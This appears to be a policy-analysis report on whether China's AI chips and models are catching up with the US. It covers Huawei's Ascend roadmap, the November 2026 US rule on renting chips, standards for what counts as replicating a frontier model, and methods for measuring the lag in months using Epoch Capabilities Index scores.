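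Adding chips also adds traffic between them. In the CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei can't do this for the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips, so distant chips share links that can get congested. The system works well if the software keeps heavy traffic among neighbours. Mixture-of-experts models may suit it, because developers can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are small. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works across a whole SuperPoD.

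### Parity with a product and parity with a firm

Huawei could soon match the H100 in arithmetic speed as well as memory. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, should do 2 petaflops at 8 bits, and Huawei said in September that the 960DT version would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Huawei would then match a chip that Nvidia first shipped more than four years earlier. To match Nvidia as a firm, Huawei would need its best chip to equal whatever Nvidia is selling at the time.

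On that measure, Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should roughly equal the B200 of late 2024. Epoch AI also expects the gap in speed per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on Rubin (35 petaflops) and the 950 (2 petaflops). The 960DT's new schedule makes this look too pessimistic. If the chip arrives on time and doubles the 950's speed, the gap will be about nine times, which is still wider than the gap of nearly seven times between the B300 and the 950.

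### Is Huawei closing in?

People who think Huawei can compete with Nvidia point out that customers use systems, not single chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis judged Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in the systems that connect them. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, concedes that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but is confident that Huawei's clusters are competitive, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026). Price also helps Huawei. If its 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

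Demand in China is also strong. Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years. With more customers, more people will find faults in CANN, which is how CUDA improved.

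Huawei also plans to get around the limits of its lithography with LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits so that more transistors fit over the same area. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, increased transistor density by 54%. By 2031 it wants to match the density of a "1.4-nanometre" process, which would be several generations ahead of anything SMIC can print in a single layer. Chinese firms are experienced at assembling chips, and US export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding the layers.

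The sceptics' best argument is that Huawei doesn't have enough chips. Large systems can make good use of weak chips, but they need a great many of them. In the near term, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at most 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

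As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of each chip will matter more. LogicFolding won't reach the Ascend line until 2030, and stacking is much harder with large, hot AI chips than with phone chips. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own circuits in 2028, with denser transistors in each layer.

The optimists and sceptics disagree less than they seem to. The optimists have a good case that a Chinese developer can get a powerful cluster of domestic chips, but a much weaker one that China's total supply is approaching America's. Huawei's behaviour supports the sceptics on total supply. Malaysia is considering Ascend chips for a national AI programme, but Huawei has said that it won't expand abroad in earnest while demand at home is so high.

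### Which models use domestic chips

Most of the good news about Ascend concerns inference. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend and CANN, and gave Huawei early access that it didn't give Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei had its systems ready to run V4 on release day, and that DeepSeek itself serves the model on Ascend chips. As with Huawei's announcement about Kimi K3.1 Pro, this doesn't show which chips trained the model.

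DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training is easier to disrupt than inference, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks and one fault can stop them all. More recently, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* relayed the claim, which is one person's research and hard for outsiders to check.

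The best evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model comes from Huawei, which makes them. Its 2025 paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their theoretical speed, and describes the result as comparable to DeepSeek's R1. That was a serious achievement, but Huawei's engineers know the chips better than any customer does, and R1 was already a few months old.

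DeepSeek is now moving its software libraries from CUDA to CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Much of that work is rewriting kernels, small programs that multiply matrices or pass data between chips. Programmers tune each kernel to particular hardware, so one written for Nvidia may run slowly on another chip or not at all. Huawei has made the job easier by supporting CUDA's style of programming in the 950. The move should leave DeepSeek less exposed to American decisions. It will count as evidence about training when DeepSeek releases a strong model trained on Ascend from the start.

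### The rental rule of November 2026

Chinese developers have been able to put off this problem by renting Nvidia chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited by Business Standard, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this access. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China. Linked sites count together towards that threshold. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exemption for American companies.

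Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. The H800s used to train DeepSeek's R1 each have the same TPP as an H100 and total roughly 32 million TPP, so even a training run of that size would need a licence today.

The rule took effect on 19 November, but operators that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get licences, so much of its effect will come after mid-February 2027. Some companies reacted sooner. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. The region now has spare computing capacity.

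The same article, which relies on anonymous sources, describes delays at two developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. The new rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, but the rule can't explain much of the missed November date, because it had barely come into force. One of the sources partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation. Moonshot's problem is more clearly about compute. If it loses overseas access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, and it doesn't think capacity inside China could make up the shortfall. It plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

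### Do models need chip parity?

China doesn't need to make chips as good as Nvidia's to match US models, as long as its developers can get Nvidia's chips. Weaker chips would also be enough for a single training run. One full Huawei SuperPoD could repeat the pretraining of Kimi K2 in about two weeks if it ran without serious faults, assuming 8-bit precision and the 30% efficiency that Huawei reported for Pangu.

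But developers also need compute for experiments, post-training and serving customers, and many of them have to share Huawei's output. Chinese developers have had less compute for years. Epoch AI found that from late 2021 to January 2025, training compute for the largest Chinese language models grew 2.9 times a year, against 4.8 times for models from elsewhere. This is a shortage of total compute, whether or not better algorithms can keep making up for it. A country without chip parity could avoid such a shortage if it had four times as many chips, each half as fast as Nvidia's.

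Chip parity isn't sufficient either. Many companies own Nvidia's best chips, but very few have built a frontier model, because that also takes data, skilled researchers and a lot of money. A Chinese chip equal to Rubin wouldn't help much if SMIC could make only a few thousand of them.

The rental rule may provide a better test than any comparison of specifications. If Washington enforces it and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, domestic chips will have been good enough to keep up, unless smuggled or stockpiled Nvidia chips filled the gap. If Chinese models fall behind, the chip shortage will be one likely cause, but defences against distillation tightened at about the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate.

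## What counts as replicating a frontier model

People disagree about when a developer has replicated someone else's model. The best-studied case is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI published in May 2020. Another company had a better model seven months later, but the first apparently successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 came 23 months after publication. Both figures come from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022).

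### Cottier's definitions

Cottier uses "artifact" for any product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset, training code or an idea for a better algorithm. Diffusion happens when somebody acquires an artifact that somebody else already has. It doesn't require an exact copy, so a new model that does roughly the same job counts. The study covers four ways this can happen:

- Open publication: the artifact's creators make it public or let others do so.
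- Replication: a developer starts from random weights and trains a model with the same architecture as an existing one, and its performance differs by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two developers arrive at the same idea or result independently.

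Theft and leaks can also spread models, but Cottier left them out because they didn't seem to have mattered yet.

Cottier calls the 2% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". It came partly from intuition about how much a small difference would affect a model's usefulness, and partly from Meta's description of its model OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3. This is a bit circular, because Cottier then used the threshold to judge OPT-175B. The threshold also applies in both directions, so a model much better than GPT-3 would not count as a replication.

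### Seven months or 23

The better model was Gopher, from Google's DeepMind laboratory. Cottier classes it as incremental research. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but Cottier thinks it had not understood how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably they improved as they got larger.

Meta built OPT-175B to "roughly match" GPT-3 and give researchers access to the weights (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). So a leading laboratory was able to surpass GPT-3 in its own way within seven months, but nobody published a deliberate replica until 23 months had passed.

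The two figures also use different end points. Cottier dates Gopher to December 2020, when DeepMind produced it, but DeepMind didn't publish the paper until a year later. The date for OPT-175B is when its paper came out, about four months after training ended. The intervals are 7 and about 19 months when both are measured to the end of development, but they differ much less, at about 18 and 23 months, when both are measured to publication.

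Neither interval measures how long the work takes. Cottier estimates that the OPT project lasted about 78 days, so most of the 23 months had passed before Meta began. Later developers have reimplemented some systems faster; the usual examples are DeepSeek's R1 and the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2.

### Did OPT-175B succeed?

On the 14 benchmarks that Cottier could compare, OPT-175B's accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average, so it only just passed. Results varied a lot between tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported that, without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. They left two tasks out of their averages because each seemed to favour one of the models. On one of these, the reading test MultiRC, they couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's service.

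Some of the tests were also too small to detect a 2% difference. One had 104 questions, which gives a single score a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. For two models that each get about half the answers right, the number of questions needed to measure the difference to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n \approx 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}800$$

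if their errors are independent. Fewer will do if the models tend to fail on the same questions.

Many people who used OPT-175B thought it was clearly worse than GPT-3. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), a researcher's blog post, counts a model as a failure if it is at least as large as GPT-3 but doesn't match the performance in the GPT-3 paper. By that standard, it judges both OPT-175B and BLOOM, a public model of similar size, to be failures to some extent. It suggests several causes for OPT-175B's weakness: Meta didn't train a classifier to remove low-quality web pages, as OpenAI had, left many duplicates in its data, and repeatedly changed its training settings during the run. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has retrained OPT-175B with each fault corrected to see which ones mattered.

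OpenAI kept improving GPT-3 after 2020, so people who tried both models in 2022 were often comparing OPT-175B with a much better product than the one Meta had set out to match. But Cottier also came to think that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall, and wrote in early 2023 that it probably shouldn't have counted as a successful replication. If so, 23 months is a lower bound on how long a deliberate replication took.

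### Six standards

The least demanding standard is having a copy of the weights. One can check this by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each file. If someone has altered the weights, comparing them with the originals will usually still reveal where they came from. Having a copy doesn't show that a firm could have made the model.

Repeating the recipe means training a new model from random weights with the same architecture, data and procedure. Good evidence would be the code, the data and a log of the run, along with a smaller version that outsiders had trained by the same method. When Meta tried to replicate GPT-3, it published its code and a logbook. Zhang and colleagues report that the run used 992 Nvidia chips and that hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times in two months. But Meta could not repeat GPT-3's recipe exactly, because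 OpenAI had not disclosed all of it. Meta assembled its own data and used a different activation function (a simple formula that the network applies to numbers inside each layer), so even the architecture was only approximately the same.

A third standard is to match the leader's scores on chosen tests, which is easy to check but also easy to fake. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained very small models directly on the public questions and answers of HELM-lite, a set of ten tests. One model, with 69 million parameters (about 2,500 times fewer than GPT-3), was trained on nine of the tests and beat the best published score on all nine, including 98.0% against 95.6% on school mathematics problems. It scored zero on the tenth test, which it had not seen, while the best real model scored 97.2%. Hasan and colleagues built this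 as a worst case, and it isn't evidence that any company cheats in this way. But it shows that scores on public tests can't establish a model's ability without some assurance about its training data.

Matching the leader on unseen tasks is harder. The evidence has to come from held-out benchmarks in many areas, preferably run by someone who works for neither developer. Meta did this on a small scale with OPT-175B. The model had done surprisingly well at predicting the next lines of conversations, and Zhang and colleagues worried that the test conversations had got into its training data. So they tested it on an unreleased set, and it did equally well.

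Even with unseen questions, the prompt format affects a model's score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, reports results for OPT-175B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The model scored 79.1% when it judged each ending in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, little better than guessing, when one prompt listed all the endings as in a multiple-choice exam. The best format also differs between models, so a fair comparison should try several and report each model's best result, as well as its result in a common format.

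A stricter standard also requires similar cost and scale. Testing for this would take records of all the compute used, including failed runs, and evidence that the developer can supply the finished model cheaply and widely. Cottier estimates that compute for the whole OPT project cost about $6 million, against $49 million for GPT-3, though the GPT-3 figure could be from $15 million to $130 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. A follower usually pays less because it starts later, so comparing its costs with what the leader would pay at the same date gives a better measure of its skill.

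The most demanding standard is being able to build the next model without the leader. A single model can't show that a developer meets it. Strong evidence would be that a developer made an important advance before the leader did, or kept improving at about the leader's pace after losing access to the leader's outputs and unpublished methods. The standard has to allow some outside help, because almost no developer works in complete isolation. DeepMind learned from GPT-3 that scaling was worthwhile, and Meta used Nvidia's open-source training code. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken about six months (range 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them.

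A developer can meet some of the harder standards without meeting the easier ones. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, surpassed GPT-3 without repeating its recipe or needing OpenAI's weights.

### Hard cases

The table applies the six standards to four kinds of model.

| | Copy of the weights | Same recipe | Chosen tests | Unseen tasks | Cost and scale | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | For running it, with enough chips | Not shown |
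| OPT-175B | No | Partly | Roughly | Probably not | Cheaper, two years later | Not shown |
| Model equal only in coding | No | Unknown | Only in coding | Only in coding | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model trained on the leader's outputs | No | No | Often | Has to be tested | Cheaper, if one ignores the leader's costs | Not shown |

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model gets all of the model's abilities, but nobody would say the hospital had replicated it, because downloading a model doesn't give the hospital the ability to produce one.

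If a model equals the leader only in coding, its developer can fairly claim to have matched the leader's coding ability, but not its overall ability. An average score can also hide weaknesses. A model that is 6 points ahead in coding and 4 points behind in each of four other areas is 2 points behind on average, so it would pass Cottier's threshold despite being worse in four of the five areas. Kimi K3's results vary a good deal from test to test, so this is a practical problem.

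The hardest case to classify is a model distilled from the leading model's outputs. If it does as well as the leading model on unseen tasks, it has the ability, however it was trained. But its developer relied on the leading model for some of the training data, and may not be able to make further progress after learning all it can from those outputs or losing access to them.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

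In 1945, the Soviet Union faced a similar choice between copying and designing. Three American B-29 bombers had made emergency landings near Vladivostok the year before, and Stalin ordered an exact copy. The designer Andrei Tupolev had to give up his own bomber to make it. His team took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and flew the third, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. They analysed about 105,000 parts, and over 900 factories and institutes helped to reproduce them. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

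The Soviet Tu-4 was not quite an exact copy of the American B-29. Soviet mills couldn't make aluminium sheet in American thicknesses, so Tupolev varied the thickness from place to place, and the finished aircraft weighed only 1% more than the B-29. It had Soviet engines and cannon. Soviet industry couldn't produce large enough tyres, so agents bought them from war-surplus dealers in the West. The team also copied some of the B-29's flaws, as CBS News reported. The Tu-4 would therefore count as a replica under a standard based on what the bomber could do, at least once engineers had fixed its overheating engines, but not under one that required identical parts.

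The Soviet Union also met the standard of scale. It had nine regiments of 32 Tu-4s by 1950 and eventually a fleet of 845. The evidence is mixed on its ability to build the next aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) credits the project with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry and preparing the way for its later achievements in air and space. Smithsonian magazine agrees about the modernisation but adds that "technological inferiority persisted".

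An AI model differs from the B-29 in two ways. After capturing a B-29, the Soviet Union still had to build each copy, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy the file for almost nothing. A copy of the weights is therefore worth much more than a captured aircraft. But engineers who took the B-29 apart could measure every part they had to make, while a file of weights doesn't show the training data or the failed experiments, so it is a poor guide to making another model.

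### Is building the next model all that matters?

There is a good argument that in a long competition, only the ability to build the next frontier model counts. A country that can only copy will always be behind, and the leader can widen the gap by keeping its methods secret or cutting off access to its service. The argument is stronger if AI soon speeds up AI research.

The reply is that people can use or misuse a capability whether or not they could build its successor. The Tu-4 was a copy of another bomber, but one dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951. The Tu-4 could have reached New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, yet according to Smithsonian magazine, it and its jet successors led the United States to build new missile and gun defences.

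Models can spread even more easily. Cottier thought that no university, very small company or independent group had built a GPT-3-like model alone by 2022, but that hundreds to thousands of people could run one. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM for a day would cost about $240 in computing and produce 150 million words. To find flaws in a hospital's software, a criminal needs one sufficiently good model, whoever trained it.

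The reply is right about immediate dangers, but a copied capability often loses value over time. Jet aircraft soon made the Tu-4 obsolete, and a model that finds software flaws is less useful to attackers once defenders have used an equally good one to fix them. The capabilities a rival already has matter most for this year's attacks, while its ability to build successors matters most over a decade. Neither depends much on whether the rival used the leader's methods.

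### A working definition

In this report, a developer has replicated a named model, in the version available on a stated date, if it has trained its own model from random weights and meets four conditions. Downloading an existing model does not count, because it does not demonstrate the developer's skill. The developer can use a different recipe from the original, because requiring an identical one would make closed models, whose recipes are secret, impossible to replicate.

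- Tests: an independent tester runs both models on held-out tasks in every main area in which people use the named model, including at least coding, science and mathematics, long office tasks and cybersecurity. Both models get the same tools and time, and each gets the format that suits it best. The tester leaves out tests on which the named model scores above 90%, because a fall from 97% to 95% looks small but means two-thirds more errors.
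- Tolerance: the new model scores at most 5 percentage points lower in any area and at most 2 points lower on average. It may score higher. The tester uses enough tasks, probably several thousand, for the 95% confidence interval of each difference to stay within these limits.
- Cost: the whole project, including failed runs, costs no more than the named model did, and the new model costs at most twice as much to run per completed task.
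- Permitted help: the developer may use published research, open-source software, any chips it can buy or rent, and the knowledge that the named model exists. It may not use the weights or trade secrets of the named model's maker, or train on outputs it has collected from that maker's models.

A model that meets every condition except the one on help has matched the leader with the leader's help. Such a model may be just as dangerous or useful, but it is weaker evidence of what the developer can do alone. To show that it can build successors, a developer would have to meet all four conditions for several frontier models in a row, or overtake the leader.

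The numerical limits are judgements, like Cottier's 2%, and a tester could reasonably choose others. But the tester should choose them before seeing the scores.

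## What "months behind" means

An analyst can measure a lag in months by looking back or by looking ahead, and the two methods often give different results for the same models. A third measure of the gap, the difference in test scores, doesn't use dates. News reports rarely specify which measure they use.

### Scores, past dates and future dates

On a graph of capability over time, one line shows the best American score at each date, and a lower line shows the best Chinese score. The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines on a given day. The backward-looking gap is the horizontal distance from today's point on the follower's line left to the leader's line. It measures how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is the horizontal distance from today's point on the leader's line right to the follower's line. It measures how long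 the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

Most published estimates are based on how much earlier comparable models were released. In July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

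Suppose the leader starts at 100 points, the follower starts at 94, and both gain 1 point a month. After a year, the leader begins gaining 2 points a month while the follower continues to gain 1.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 18 | 124 | 112 | 12 | 6 months | 12 months |
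| 24 | 136 | 118 | 18 | 9 months | 18 months |

At month 18 the backward-looking gap is still six months, because the follower has only just reached the score the leader had at month 12, when the leader began improving twice as fast. The other two measures have already doubled.

If the follower speeds up instead, the forward-looking gap shrinks first. For example, if the follower gains 2 points a month from month 12 and the leader keeps its pace, the forward-looking gap at month 12 is only three months, because the follower will reach 112 at month 15. The backward-looking gap at month 12 is still six months.

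Each time gap is the score gap divided by somebody's pace:

$$\text{backward} = \frac{\text{score gap}}{\text{leader's past pace}} \qquad \text{forward} = \frac{\text{score gap}}{\text{follower's future pace}}$$

where each pace is the average over the gap in question. The leader's past pace is on record, so anyone can work out the backward-looking gap today. The follower's future pace depends on how much compute it gets, whom it hires and what it discovers, so a forward-looking gap is always a forecast. It becomes observable later, because it equals the backward-looking gap on the day the follower arrives. The 12 months in the table's second row, for instance, will be the backward-looking gap at month 30.

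A software company needs the forward-looking gap to know how long it has before a downloadable model can find its security flaws. The backward-looking gap is a good substitute only if both sides improve at the same steady pace.

The leaders' pace has changed at least once. Epoch AI tracks the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best models without step-by-step reasoning gained about 6 points a year, but the frontier has gained 14 a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

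The pace of progress may have changed again. METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, backward-looking gaps measured in late 2026 still partly reflect the leader's slower past, as at month 18 in the example.

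### Estimating a lag from a few releases

Progress comes in steps because each company releases a model every few weeks or months. A follower's new model almost never exactly matches the score of an earlier leading model, so the analyst has to decide what to compare it with.

One option is the leading model just above it. Counting from that model's release gives a short lag, arguably too short because the follower hasn't quite matched it. Counting from the leading model just below gives a long lag, because the follower has already passed it. Interpolation gives a date between the two. It assumes that the leader improved in a straight line from one release to the next:

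$$t^* = t_1 + \frac{F - s_1}{s_2 - s_1}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

Here $F$ is the follower's score, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the leading models below and above it, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their release dates. The lag is the time from $t^*$ to the follower's release.

Analysts can also fit one trend line through many of the leader's releases and another through the follower's, then measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The independent analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this option because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But a straight line hides sudden changes. If a new Chinese model really broke from the earlier trend, the fitted line would understate China's progress.

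### Kimi K3, July 2026

Scaling01 applied these methods to Kimi K3 just after Moonshot launched it on 16 July. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for the model, so scaling01 calculated an unofficial estimate from the early benchmark results and got 155.53, with a 90% interval from 153.87 to 158.21. Scaling01 warned that the estimate could change as more results came in.

On the scores available in July, K3 fell between two OpenAI models, with GPT-5.3 Codex just below it and GPT-5.4 Pro just above. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026, 161 days before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 133 days before. Measured from those release dates, K3's lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Interpolating between the two models' scores put the lag at the top of that range, because K3's score was so close to GPT-5.3 Codex's. The fitted trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

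Epoch AI later published its own score for K3, which is 157.33 points in its data from 1 September. That is nearly two points above scaling01's estimate but within that estimate's interval. K3 is still between the same two models, GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.22 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.55.

| Backward-looking lag of Kimi K3 | Scaling01, July | With Epoch AI's September scores |
|---|---|---|
| From the model above (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
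| From the model below (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Interpolated | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| By trend | 6.1 months | 5.1 months |

The last figure comes from finding when Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier reaches K3's score of 157.33, which is around 10 February. Scaling01 compared two trend lines instead. The difference in method probably mattered little in July, because K3's preliminary score was right on the existing Chinese trend, as Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3*.

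The uncertainty in K3's score matters more than the choice of method. At 14 points a year, one ECI point is worth about 26 days. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70, and Epoch's trend line passed those scores in early December 2025 and mid-April 2026. That would put K3 about three to seven months behind, even if the trend line were exact.

Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score as results accumulate, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has moved closer to the frontier. K3's score was higher in September, but Claude Fable 5's had risen more, from 160 in scaling01's article to 162.48, so the gap between them grew slightly, from about 4.5 points to 5.2. A gap calculated from one model's July score and another's September score would be meaningless.

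To measure the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would equal Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had no score for that model, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's version of the index and got 161 (90% interval: 158 to 166). The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Moonshot's own trend line reaches that score on 23 December 2026 (8.6 months), and Z.ai's on 31 December (8.8 months).

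These gaps start in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than three months before K3 came out. From K3's launch, the predicted wait was a little over five months on Moonshot's trend and nearly eight on China's. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff could already use a version of Mythos Preview, would add about six weeks to each forward-looking gap.

The forecasts are much less certain than the backward-looking figures. With Mythos Preview's score and date held fixed, the 90% range for the Chinese trend is 8.7 to 14.4 months, and that range assumes the trend continues. A single model can also change a company's trend a lot. When scaling01 added Mythos Preview to Anthropic's releases, Anthropic's fitted pace rose from 18.1 to 25 points a year. Picking the Chinese company with the steepest trend also tends to make the forecast too optimistic, because some of that steepness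 may be luck.

### When a follower counts as level

Suppose a Chinese model scores one point below an American one, and the margin of error is three points. Some analysts would call the two models level and others wouldn't, and this choice can change the reported lag by months.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones for Epoch AI. This is nearly a comparison between China and the US, because every leading open-weight model in the period studied was Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was "not significantly better" than that model.

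Edwards and Emberson used a statistical method called the bootstrap to decide which differences between models' scores were significant. It draws benchmark results at random from the full set, repeating some and omitting others, and recalculates every model's score. After many rounds, the spread of the scores shows how much they depend on which results happened to be available. If the open-weight model beat an earlier leading model in at least 5% of the rounds, they treated it as having plausibly caught up.

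Under this rule, the average lag was four months. With the same models, tests and dates, it rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

In the four-month estimate, an open-weight model can count as caught up even when it is probably worse, as long as the data can't rule out that it is equal. Noisier data would therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier, even if the models stayed the same. The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is much closer to the stricter answer than to four months.

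Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models, counting two models as equal if their scores were within 1 ECI point. On that basis, Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models was only 3 months over nearly the same period, January 2023 to October 2025. Some of the difference is real, because Meta's open-weight Llama models were ahead of the Chinese ones for part of that time. The rest probably comes mostly from the different definitions of "equal".

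A fixed tolerance is easy to understand, but it can make the result depend on tiny differences. In the September data, K3 is 1.22 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so it just fails to match it under the 1-point rule. Under that rule, the last day on which the leading American model was no better than K3 was 4 March 2026, so K3's lag at launch was 4.4 months. If the tolerance were 1.25 points, K3 would match GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag would be 2.8 months, counted from 22 April, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

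### The day of the measurement

A follower's lag also depends on the day it is measured. Between the follower's releases, the backward-looking gap grows by one day every day, because its best model stays the same while the leader's equivalent model gets older. When the follower releases a better model, the gap drops at once.

Epoch AI's September data show a large drop in July 2026. Before K3, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.55 points. American models had passed that score on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. If the clock starts on the day the leader moved ahead, with no tolerance for small differences, the gap was:

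- 5.2 months on 19 May, when Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max
- 7.1 months on 15 July, the day before K3
- 4.4 months on 16 July, when K3 came out
- 5.9 months on 1 September, because no newer Chinese model in the data had beaten K3

So one person could truthfully have said the gap was seven months on a Wednesday, and another that it was four and a half months the next day. Articles about the gap tend to appear when a Chinese company launches an impressive model, which is when the gap is smallest. Epoch AI avoids this bias in both studies by averaging the gap over every day.

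A large American advance can widen the score gap immediately but barely change the backward-looking gap in months until Chinese models get near the new level. On 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the top score from 158.55 to 161.71. The best Chinese model at the time, Kimi K2.6, had 151.00, so the score gap grew from about 7.6 points to 10.7. The backward-looking gap grew only by its usual one day, because GPT-5.5 Pro didn't change the date American models first passed 151. The forward-looking gap also changes immediately, but nobody can measure it yet.

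People also disagree about which American date to count from. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online post, put the gap at less than two months because Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on one index, though the two releases were about two and a half months apart. Another estimate in the same discussion is about six months, based on counting Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February.

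### How much a month is worth

A lag of seven months means more when the leader is improving quickly. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If time horizons double every $d$ months, a follower that is $g$ months behind can handle tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

$$2^{g/d}$$

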